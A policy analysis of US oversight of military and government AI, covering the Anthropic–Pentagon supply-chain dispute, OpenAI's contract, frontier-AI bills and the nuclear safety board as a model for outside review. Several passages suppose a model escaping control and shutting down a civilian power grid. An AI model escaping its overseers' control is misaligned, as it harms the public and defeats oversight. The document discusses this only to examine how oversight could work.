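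Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide services without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

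Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies began cutting off access within days.

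The formal designation came on 3 March and relied on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day later, he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One applies only to the Defense Department (10 U.S.C. 3252) and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713), covers the supply chain risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

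Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already blocked the government's actions for five months when she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had:

- unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism
- denied it a fair process before punishing it
- misapplied the law on adversaries
- exceeded its powers by telling defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic

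The government also weakened its own case by conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it had no evidence that Anthropic could get into an installed system. Lin noted that the government was still discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. But she did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, because the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

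The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 act. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority's reasoning depended on the word "manipulate". The judges held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The government did not need to prove a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*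 (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in department work. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and Lin's decision against the wider ban was still in effect after that ruling.

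The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018.

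The Pentagon's supporters have a serious argument about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know in advance what a tool will refuse to do. But the usual remedy is to buy a different tool, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch.

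The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, made this point in a brief supporting a rehearing. They warned that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. But the majority relied partly on an unresolved contract dispute, so a court might treat a company without such a dispute differently.

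Contract terms were a weak check on military AI. Anthropic could not tell whether the department was obeying them, and when the two disagreed over the terms, the department imposed a penalty that the company estimated could have cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Contracts are also an odd way to settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, because a company's executives are not chosen by voters and can change their minds.

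### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and soon published parts of it. Under the three limits OpenAI listed, the department would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The published contract language is looser than that list. It lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. Its clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, and the 2023 weapons directive allows some weapons to attack without that control. Anthropic's prohibition would have covered lethal autonomous warfare even where the law and Pentagon policy allowed it.

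After criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance in early March. The revised clause forbids intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. This addresses part of Amodei's concern about gaps in the law. But because the clause covers only "intentional" surveillance, it could still allow a system to collect data on Americans while looking for someone else.

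OpenAI relies more on technical control. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety measures in place and involve security-cleared staff. If that works as described, OpenAI could notice a violation that Anthropic would have missed. Amodei criticised the arrangement in a leaked memo to his staff, calling its safety layer "safety theater".

NSPM-11, issued three months later, may conflict with OpenAI's approach because a safety filter that blocks a military request could count as preventing the use of a system. The Pentagon could avoid a conflict by approving the filter in advance, but it would then be deciding which of the company's safeguards remain.

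### Watchdogs, from inside the departments to Congress

Inspectors general audit and investigate their own departments, and can normally see any record they need. The Pentagon's inspector general has less power to examine military AI, because the defence secretary can stop an audit to protect operational plans, intelligence or other sensitive matters. The secretary must then explain the decision to Congress.

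Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate them. The offices kept working, but new inspectors general have good reason to fear that an embarrassing report on a favoured AI programme could end their careers.

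The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency with five seats. It reviews counterterrorism programmes and can see classified information, so it would be well placed to examine AI surveillance of Americans. It has no general authority over military AI, and a targeting system for a conventional war would fall outside its mandate. The board needs three members for a quorum to open new investigations. Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, and it had one left at the end of that year.

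The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, which makes it more independent than any inspector general. It has wide access to the Pentagon's records but has long struggled to get information from the intelligence agencies, which can withhold details of their operations.

In July 2025 the GAO reported that 11 agencies had listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. The numbers came from the agencies' own inventories, so the rise may partly reflect better record-keeping. The GAO also described the agencies' difficulties, but it did not test whether the models gave good answers. In 2023 it had found that the Pentagon lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI.

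Congressional committees have the most power, because they can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, receive classified briefings and cut a programme's funding. The armed services and intelligence committees oversee most military and intelligence AI. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing its autonomous-weapons directive, and must report periodically until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

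Notices to Congress can contain little detail, however. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, he had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available and explain the decision to several committees. Lin found that his letters did not describe any alternatives the department had considered. Her order, which resulted from a company's lawsuit rather than a committee's inquiry, may be the most detailed public account of how the Pentagon obtained and tested a frontier model.

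From January, the committees' new Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican support. The first document they receive could be the steering committee's report on advanced AI, due at the end of that month.

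## Would a board's remit reach AI used by the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and other departments?

A federal board could usually examine a model that a company sells to the public, even if the Pentagon also buys it. It would have doubtful authority over a version the company alters for classified networks, and the weakest authority over a model an agency builds for itself. Neither Senator Warner's July bill (S. 5061) nor the FRONTIER Act would give its new body a general power to review how an agency uses a model, such as to rank targets or stop someone's benefits.

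The bills impose duties on AI companies, but their drafters mostly did not specify what happens when the government is the customer, developer or user. That omission causes most of the uncertainty about a board's remit.

### The words that decide coverage

S. 5061 places its main duty on a "provider" that "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model. The bill's definitions do not include "provider". The bill fines "whoever" breaks the rule for each day that a model "controlled by that person" is available. Its testing section neither exempts nor expressly includes national security, government customers or federal contractors.

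The FRONTIER Act defines its scope more precisely. A frontier developer must be an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and to "deploy" a model is to make it available in commerce to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Under the U.S. House text, sharing a model mainly so that the recipient can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

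Warner's September bill and the MONITOR Act tie their duties to a model's release, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before "internal or external deployment", according to Hashim and colleagues. Published summaries of the three bills do not explain whether giving a model to a military command counts as a release or a deployment. The SAFE AI Act's wording may also change. When its sponsors published their outline in November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees.

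Executive Order 14409 invites developers to submit models but does not require them to. The Super Intelligence Force has no published authority to examine any particular model.

### Five cases

The table applies these terms to five ways the government might use a frontier model. "Covered" means that the body, or a tester working under the same law, could examine the model. For the benefits case, the table instead shows whether the body could review how the agency decides claims. The FRONTIER row uses the July text.

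| | Public model the Pentagon also buys | Version altered for classified networks | Model built only for government use | Civilian agency's benefits decisions | Open-weight model on an agency's machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S. 5061 (Warner, July) | Covered | Unclear | Agency-built: not covered. Contractor-built: unclear | Not covered | Covered at release only |
| Warner's September bill | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, probably not | Covered at release; unclear afterwards |
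| FRONTIER Act | Covered | Unclear, probably yes | Agency-built: not covered. Contractor-built: unclear, probably yes | Not covered | Covered at release; unclear if altered |
| MONITOR Act | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, probably not | Covered at release; unclear afterwards |
| SAFE AI Act | Covered | Unclear, probably yes | Unclear | Unclear, probably not | Covered at release; unclear afterwards |
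| Executive Order 14409 | Covered, but early access is voluntary | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The easiest case is a model sold to both the public and the Pentagon, because selling it to the Pentagon does not free the company from duties that cover the public product. Even then, those duties may bring little scrutiny. Under S. 5061, the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, would do the testing. Under the executive order, the NSA might not see the model until it was on sale.

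### A version for classified networks

Suppose a company launches a model in March after completing every required review. In June it delivers a version to a military command, retrained to answer weapons questions that the public model refuses to answer.

On a broad reading of S. 5061, the June delivery needs its own review, because the company has sold a frontier model and a sale to the government is still commerce. Vehicle safety law offers some support for this reading. It covers vehicles that companies sell or introduce into interstate commerce, and its regulations exempt vehicles made for the armed forces to contract specifications and sold directly to them. Regulators would have had little need for that exemption if the law didn't cover military sales. The comparison is imperfect, because the vehicle law mentions sales as well as introduction into commerce.

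The narrow reading relies on the rest of the Senate bill. The headings of the relevant provisions refer to testing before "public release". The bill would also require every provider to register a frontier model before introducing it into commerce, in a registry of models "available to the public". If the classified version counted, the company would have to list a secret product in a registry of public ones. Because the wording is ambiguous, judges can use the headings and neighbouring clauses to interpret it.

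A court could accept either reading. A cautious company facing daily fines would probably give the NSA access. The law firm King & Spalding advised businesses that supply AI to the federal government to assess how Warner's legislative package might affect them, so it evidently did not assume an exemption. But the NSA might be the customer for the classified version, and would then be testing a product it was about to use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would have no right to see the results.

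The FRONTIER Act probably covers the altered version, because its definition of "deploy" requires a third party, such as the Pentagon, rather than a public release. The Act also requires a large developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk to apply to "each frontier model" the developer has.

The duty to report on a changed model is less clear. The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. One of its examples is "releasing a model weight", but giving the weights to a single military customer may or may not count as a release. If the only added danger comes from what the command may lawfully do with the model, the company could argue that no new assessment is necessary, because the bill does not count that danger as catastrophic risk.

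The new under secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could settle part of this question. But *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the official's rulemaking authority as "narrow", so a regulation could do little to widen the law's reach into government.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity has at least two plausible meanings. Suppose a military command uses a model to direct a strike without meaningful human oversight, and the strike lawfully kills 60 enemy soldiers. The exclusion clearly seems meant to cover this case, because otherwise a Commerce official would have to treat an ordinary act of war as a safety failure.

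Now suppose the command is lawfully using the model to plan supply flights when the model escapes its controls and shuts down a civilian power grid. Under a narrow reading of the clause, this risk would still count because the government did not order or intend the shutdown, while under a broad reading it would be excluded because it arose from a lawful programme. The narrow reading makes more sense in a safety law, particularly since the bill lists evasion of a user's control as a danger. But the clause refers to a risk "from" lawful activity, so Pentagon lawyers could reasonably argue for the broad reading.

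Someone would also have to decide whether the activity was lawful, but the bill's definitions do not assign that decision to anyone. A Commerce official who doubted that a secret operation was legal would probably have to rely on the Pentagon's own lawyers or the Justice Department.

The exclusion affects incident reports less. The House bill lists loss of control and unauthorised access to weights as critical safety incidents, whether or not they pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that learned of an escape on a military network would therefore seem to have 72 hours to report it. The military command would have no such duty unless it was itself a frontier developer, and the company might never learn of the escape. If it did, reporting the incident could conflict with protecting classified information. The bill allows redactions, but it lets state attorneys general opt in to receive some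 reports, and few of them would normally be entitled to details of a classified system.

The stakes would be higher under MONITOR, because a model needs approval before release. If delivery to a command counts as a release, the Commerce Department could keep the Pentagon from getting a model it wants for an operation. Congress could give Commerce that power, but a court would probably want clearer evidence that it had done so than the single word "release".

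The case for covering the classified version is strongest under SAFE AI, because its evaluators would already be working inside the company when staff retrained the model, and its tests before internal deployment would not depend on a public launch. However, Representative Celeste Maloy, quoted by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes checks before systems "go into wide use", and a model on one classified network is not in wide use. The evaluators would also need the right security clearances.

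The Kill Switch Act, which is not in the table, could exclude government versions of AI systems through a financial threshold, without mentioning them. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. If a classified version counted as a separate system, revenue from a contract that size would be well below the $500 million threshold.

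### Models the government builds itself

S. 5061 seems not to apply to an agency that trains a model and keeps it on its own computers, because the agency has no customers and does not introduce the model into commerce in any ordinary sense. The word "whoever" in the bill's penalty clause makes it harder to argue that the bill does apply.

The Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), a company had accused the Postal Service of infringing its patent on a way of processing undeliverable post. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent, using a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. The Court applied the presumption and held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency could not use the procedure because nothing in the statute showed that Congress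 had meant to include agencies.

The default definition of "person" in federal law, which also applies to "whoever", lists individuals, companies and similar private bodies but not the government. A court would therefore presume that the fine in S. 5061 does not apply to an agency, unless someone could show otherwise from the text or context. The bill's open-ended word "provider" is unlikely to overcome that presumption.

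Congress can overcome the presumption by defining "person" differently. The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines it to include any "government or governmental subdivision or agency". In 2024, in *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz*, a unanimous Supreme Court allowed a borrower to sue the department under that act for giving credit agencies false information about his loan.

The FRONTIER Act uses "entity" instead of "person", so the presumption that "person" excludes the government does not apply directly. An agency would still have to be "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" to count as a developer, a phrase that fits poorly with an intelligence agency training a model in its own data centre. The foundation model must also be "made available or used" in commerce. A lawyer could argue that agencies operate in commerce because they buy chips and electricity across state lines, but that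 reading would make nearly every public body a commercial operator. Even if an agency counted as a developer, it would probably avoid the duties of a large one, because those depend on gross revenue and agencies get most of their money from Congress.

Enforcement against a federal agency would also be awkward. Under S. 5061, the Attorney General would have to fine an agency that the Justice Department normally defends in court, and the fine would move money from one public account to another. If the agency refused to pay, the president, who oversees both sides, could tell them to settle. Executive agencies that cannot resolve a legal dispute with each other usually take it to the Attorney General rather than a judge.

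One federal agency can still regulate another despite these obstacles. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations of hazardous waste and water pollution laws, because Congress had not clearly allowed it. Within months, Congress amended the hazardous waste law to include federal departments in its definition of "person" and to let the Environmental Protection Agency issue orders to them, while allowing the president to exempt a facility when the country's paramount interest required it. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 1997 that the agency could also fine other federal agencies under the Clean Air Act.

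The president could issue an executive order requiring every agency to submit the frontier models it builds to the NSA for review. This would not need a statute, and the presumption about "person" would not prevent it. The section of Executive Order 14409 on frontier models is addressed to outside developers and contains no such requirement. The framework that implements it is secret, so the table marks this case as unclear.

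Contractors are different, because a private company is a "person" even when it works for the Pentagon. If a company trains a frontier model in its own data centre and delivers it to an intelligence agency, the FRONTIER Act probably applies, because the company operates in commerce and gives the model to a third party. The company could try to use the exception for models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but that would fail once the agency began using the model for its real work.

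A board's remit is less clear if the agency owns the computers and data and the contractor supplies only engineers. The contractor could argue that the agency trained the model with hired help, so the contractor never "made available" anything to a third party. Under S. 5061, it could also argue that it is not the model's provider. How an agency writes the contract could therefore affect whether a review happens.

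Retraining creates a further complication under the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and a contractor then uses 3 × 10^23 more to adapt it for a military command:

3 × 10^26 + 3 × 10^23 = 3.003 × 10^26

The contractor has added only 0.1% to the computing power used for the original training. But the bill counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A literal reading could make the contractor a frontier developer with its own reporting duties. The more natural reading would require the contractor to do most of the training itself, or at least make a major change, but the definition does not include that requirement.

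### Open weights on an agency's own machines

An agency can download an open-weight model without a contract and without the developer's knowledge. Any review the law requires must therefore happen when the developer publishes the weights.

The FRONTIER Act clearly covers the publication of model weights by a developer within its scope, because publication makes the model available for copying and modification. S. 5061 probably does as well, although a company that gives away its weights might argue that a free download is not commerce. The company would have a better argument under the penalty clause, which imposes a daily fine while a model "controlled by that person" is available. Because the company no longer controls the copies after publication, it could claim that the fine stopped, or never began, at that point. A court might reject this as an obvious loophole, since open weights are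 the hardest kind of release to reverse, but Warner could avoid the argument by deleting the words "controlled by that person".

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The words "foreign commerce" may cover a Chinese company that offers a model to Americans, but a fine would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets. Embedded evaluators also could not easily test a model in an office in Beijing. The executive order works better here, because the NSA can download the weights and run its benchmarks without anyone's permission.

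None of this guarantees a review of what the agency does next. The agency might remove the model's safeguards, retrain it on tax records or connect it to an agent that can send emails. It is still not a provider under S. 5061. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could in theory count as a developer by the fine-tuning argument, but the same objection about operating in commerce would apply. The original developer would not be responsible for reporting a modification that it neither made nor knew about.

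### Reaching the government through its vendor

A duty on the vendor can improve a government model indirectly. If testers find in March that a model readily helps with cyberattacks, the company can fix the underlying model before it makes a version for a military command in June. The Pentagon then gets a safer starting point, even though no board has authority over it. This works best when the government buys something close to the public product and installs updates quickly.

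Ordering a company to withdraw a model works poorly once the model is running on a closed military network. Under President Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, agencies must ensure that a company cannot disable a system the military depends on or materially change it without approval. If the Commerce Secretary used the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to order a withdrawal, the company could stop selling and updating the model, but it might have no way to switch off the military's copy. Commerce would have to order the Pentagon to do that, which raises the problem of one department trying to command another.

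The emergency power, too, would be limited to an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. That definition keeps the exclusion for lawful federal activity, so Commerce could not stop the company from supplying a model simply because the military planned to use it lawfully in a dangerous way.

Anthropic's draft bill raises the question of whether a safety law could weaken the Pentagon's authority over its own suppliers. Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the draft explicitly prohibits any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's "development, deployment, or internal use".

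If a court read the clause literally, the Defense Secretary might have trouble ordering contractors to stop using a faulty model. The more sensible reading is that a customer who stops using a product has not "suspended" it in the legal sense. But the clause matters to Anthropic, which the Pentagon cut off in February, so Congress would be wise to state whether the clause limits the government as a buyer or only as a regulator. The FRONTIER Act's clause on exclusive emergency powers needs the same clarification.

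Harm from government use of AI could also lead to lawsuits against the developer. If a model used by an agency broke into a hospital's network, SAFE AI's liability rule might let the hospital sue the developer even if it could not easily sue the agency.

The vendor might then claim the protection that courts give to military contractors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, argues that rules written for traditional weapons and equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even from liability for risks they should have foreseen. The main rule comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a military helicopter. A contractor can escape liability for a design defect under state law if:

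- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

A company that sold the Pentagon a standard model would struggle to meet the contractor defence's requirement for precise specifications. A company that retrained a model to a command's detailed instructions would have a better chance. The defence displaces state-law claims, so it would not automatically defeat a new right to sue that Congress created in SAFE AI. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the bill whether contractors keep the defence.

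The same proposal says that AI has no equivalent of the rules that require new weapons to pass safety reviews and independent tests before they reach the field. That goes too far, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires reviews of many weapons that use AI, and Pentagon staff tested each new version of Claude. But the proposal is right that general-purpose models do not have to pass a common independent test like those for major weapons.

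### Reviewing a model and reviewing its use

Even a board with full access to a model might have no authority over the decisions people make with it. A model review covers what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and whether it could escape control. A separate use review is needed to judge whether a particular organisation should rely on the model for a particular task, with what data, under whose supervision and under what law.

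Take the benefits agency that uses a model to flag claims that look fraudulent. Imagine that it receives one million claims, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

10,000 × 90% = 9,000 fraudulent claims flagged

990,000 × 5% = 49,500 honest claims flagged

In this invented example, about 85% of the people the system flags are honest, and the problem is common whenever a system searches for something rare. A board that tests for help with malware or pathogens would not find it. Nor would the board see it in a general accuracy score, because the share of flagged people who are honest depends on how many claims in that programme are fraudulent.

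Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on what the agency does when a claim is flagged. Most honest claimants may never notice if an official just rereads the file, but some may lose their homes if the agency stops their payments for three months. The agency could switch from one approach to the other without changing the model, so nothing would prompt a new model review.

S. 5061 comes closest to addressing this problem in its voluntary incident database. It defines an AI safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system's operation will endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". A fault that cut off sick people's benefits could qualify, and public bodies may submit reports. But the agency would not have to report the fault, and a report would not entitle claimants to a hearing or to repayment of lost benefits. A benefits agency could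 also pay to test its model in the NSA's test environment, but the bill would not require it to.

The FRONTIER Act is even less suited to benefits decisions. Lost payments might exceed $1 billion, but a model that wrongly flags honest people while working as its operators intended would not normally meet the Act's other conditions for a catastrophic risk, such as a loss of control.

A board cannot settle every question about target selection by testing a model. It might find that a model correctly identifies tanks in 95% of satellite images, but it would not learn from that test whether officers look for civilians near the tank, whether they have ten seconds or an hour to check the result, or whether they may lawfully attack. Those depend on the commander's orders and the law of war. The model might also be less accurate in a new region with different terrain and vehicles.

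When an agency uses AI for surveillance, greater accuracy can make the model more intrusive. A model that combines location records, purchases and messages into accurate profiles of individuals may pass every reliability test. Surveillance law determines whether the agency may collect and combine those records. A board that could only approve or reject the model would have no authority to decide this, and the same model might be suitable for other work, such as translating foreign newspapers.

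Model reviews can still help the people who review how departments use AI. If a board published the conditions under which a model becomes unreliable, a military lawyer or an agency's AI officer could ask whether their own system operates under those conditions. But somebody would have to pass on the findings, and the department using the model would have to ask about them. The Pentagon and the civilian agencies have their own rules for these reviews, and none of the bodies in the table has a published power to enforce those rules.

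Agencies do not always carry out their own checks. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* cites an audit by the Agriculture Department's inspector general, which found that 73 of the department's 82 identified AI uses lacked an authorisation to operate and were missing from its cybersecurity tracking system. A federal review of every underlying model would not have replaced the missing authorisations, because an authorisation covers the system the department runs, including its data and connections.

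Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act shows that Congress can include government systems in a board's remit. The bill would create a five-member board that could issue subpoenas and investigate major cybersecurity incidents involving "federal civilian information systems and non-federal systems", as well as near misses and failures of regulatory oversight. The board would have to publish its findings.

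The bill would let outsiders investigate a civilian agency after a serious breach that involved AI. It would probably leave out military and intelligence systems, since it names only civilian ones on the federal side. The bill also concerns cybersecurity, so a benefits model that flagged thousands of honest people without having been hacked would fall outside the board's main work. The board would not be a regulator, so it could recommend that an agency change how it uses AI but could not order the change.

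## Should an outside board oversee defence and intelligence AI?

Congress could extend a board's remit to military and intelligence AI by naming the agencies in a statute. The case for outside review is strong for the models these agencies use and how they test those models, but much weaker for individual operations, where commanders have to decide quickly and answer for the result. American experience with nuclear weapons plants suggests that writing a board's powers into law would be easier than making a department respect them.

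### Arguments for an outside reviewer

Military and intelligence uses of AI can do some of the most serious harm. A model that recommends targets can contribute to deaths on the day a command installs it. Dario Amodei's warning to the Pentagon about Claude's reliability in autonomous warfare reflected the same concern, and it is more credible because it put a large contract at risk. But going without a useful model can also lead to deaths, for instance if a command is slower to detect an incoming missile. These stakes justify careful review, but they do not show that an outside board should conduct it.

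The argument for an outside board is that an agency's incentives make it a poor judge of the risks of a capability it wants. Congress reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons plants in 1988. According to GAO's 2025 review, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the plants had put production ahead of safety because of Cold War urgency. Accidents at civilian reactors then led lawmakers to doubt that the Energy Department could keep its plants safe without independent oversight.

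Commanders have good reason to want tools that work, since their own troops suffer when equipment fails. That incentive does much less to protect a civilian living near a target or an American whose records an analyst searches. It also does little to prevent rare accidents. If a system has a 5% chance of failing badly each year, an officer who spends two years in the post has about a 90% chance of leaving before it does.

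Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that outsiders cannot see how a national security agency works and that the AI's reasoning is hard to follow. A person whom an intelligence model wrongly flags may never find out, and so may never have the chance to appeal that someone who loses a benefit has. Congressional committees and inspectors general are supposed to make up for this, but Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic contained little detail, and few committee staff could test a frontier model themselves.

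### Arguments for leaving it to the chain of command

Hegseth's objection to a vendor having a veto over the Pentagon also applies to a board, because members who blocked a system would not have to answer for soldiers who died without it. This is a good argument against giving a board a veto but a poor one against letting it advise, because a commander who reads a critical report and uses the system anyway is still responsible and can no longer claim not to have known about the danger.

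Outside review could also cause the kind of delay that President Trump's June memorandum was meant to end. A board could review a model before deployment, when Pentagon staff already run their own tests, but it could not check a target when an officer has ten seconds to decide. Reviewing the model might add weeks, so the law would need an exception for urgent operations. The exception would also need an expiry date, or officials could routinely claim urgency to skip a review.

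Leaks are a more serious worry, especially if the board keeps its own copies of model weights or classified test results. The board could reduce the risk by testing models on the agency's machines and keeping no copies. Giving a few dozen more cleared people access would add some risk, but the Pentagon's cloud providers already work on these systems.

Finding those people would be harder. Gottheimer objects that private verifiers lack capacity and clearances, and the same could be true of a public board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an established agency, lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. An AI board would compete for staff with the NSA and CAISI, and could weaken the testing teams it was meant to check. Borrowing staff from those agencies would cost less, but the reviewers would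 later return to the organisations they had judged.

Supporters of the present system can also point to the Pentagon's testers, lawyers and weapons reviews. Internal review can work well when the reviewers have enough authority and time, and the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme is probably the best American example. Its director serves eight years and is responsible for reactors from design to disposal, so the same person often has to deal with the results of early shortcuts. The Pentagon's AI office, which answers to Emil Michael, has no similar protection.

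### How the nuclear safety board works

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the closest American precedent for outside oversight of secret defence work. It has about 110 staff to cover roughly 100 facilities at ten Energy Department sites, and keeps resident inspectors at five of those sites. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to the same party, and none may work for the department or its contractors.

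The nuclear board cannot fine the department or close a plant. Its main power is to make the Energy Secretary answer its recommendations, under a statute that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) has published with its amendments:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft at least 30 days before it makes a final recommendation.
2. It publishes the recommendation, apart from any classified information, and invites comments.
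3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and the board can allow up to 45 more.
4. If the secretary rejects it, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision and must explain it to six congressional committees.
5. If the secretary accepts it, a plan is due within 90 days. The department should finish the work within another year or tell Congress why it has not.

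The president decides when a threat is imminent or severe. The board can issue subpoenas and set binding deadlines for reports, including classified ones. But it cannot delay construction of a new facility, even if it thinks the design is unsafe.

The board does not oversee some of the most sensitive work. The U.S. Code excludes naval nuclear propulsion and the transport of nuclear explosives from its oversight. The board can ask whether a fire could spread through a building where people assemble warheads, but it has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves, including their design. It can still see weapons information that it needs for its other work.

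### One recommendation accepted and another rejected

Work stopped at Building 235-F at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina in the early 2000s, but the building still contained a very hazardous form of plutonium that a fire could have released. The board issued a recommendation on 9 May 2012, and Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted it two months later. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2012-1, Savannah River Site Building 235-F Safety* lists the correspondence that followed.

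The department submitted its plan that December and finished a new fire alarm system by February 2015. In June 2020 it submitted a revised plan, and 19 days later it declared every action complete, so the revision probably brought the plan into line with work already done. The board kept asking about ventilation and contamination. It closed the recommendation on 28 May 2025, just over 13 years after issuing it, but still wanted annual reports. The Department of Energy (2026) sent the latest one in July.

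The building did become safer. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Ensuring DOE Safely Deactivates and Decommissions Nuclear Facilities*, the department cut off all electrical power to the building, which made a fire much less likely, and removed much of the plutonium from its shielded cells. The board was describing its own success, and the department might have done some of the work anyway. Still, the board kept asking about an unused building for 13 years, under three presidents, which an office inside the department might not have done.

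The result was different in June 2019, when the board asked for better protection at Savannah River's tritium plants. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board warned that an accident could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people (Federal Register, 2020). Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the department's nuclear weapons agency, replied that existing protection was adequate and further action would duplicate work in progress. Congress received an explanation but had no power to make the department accept the recommendation (Exchange Monitor, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 03*).

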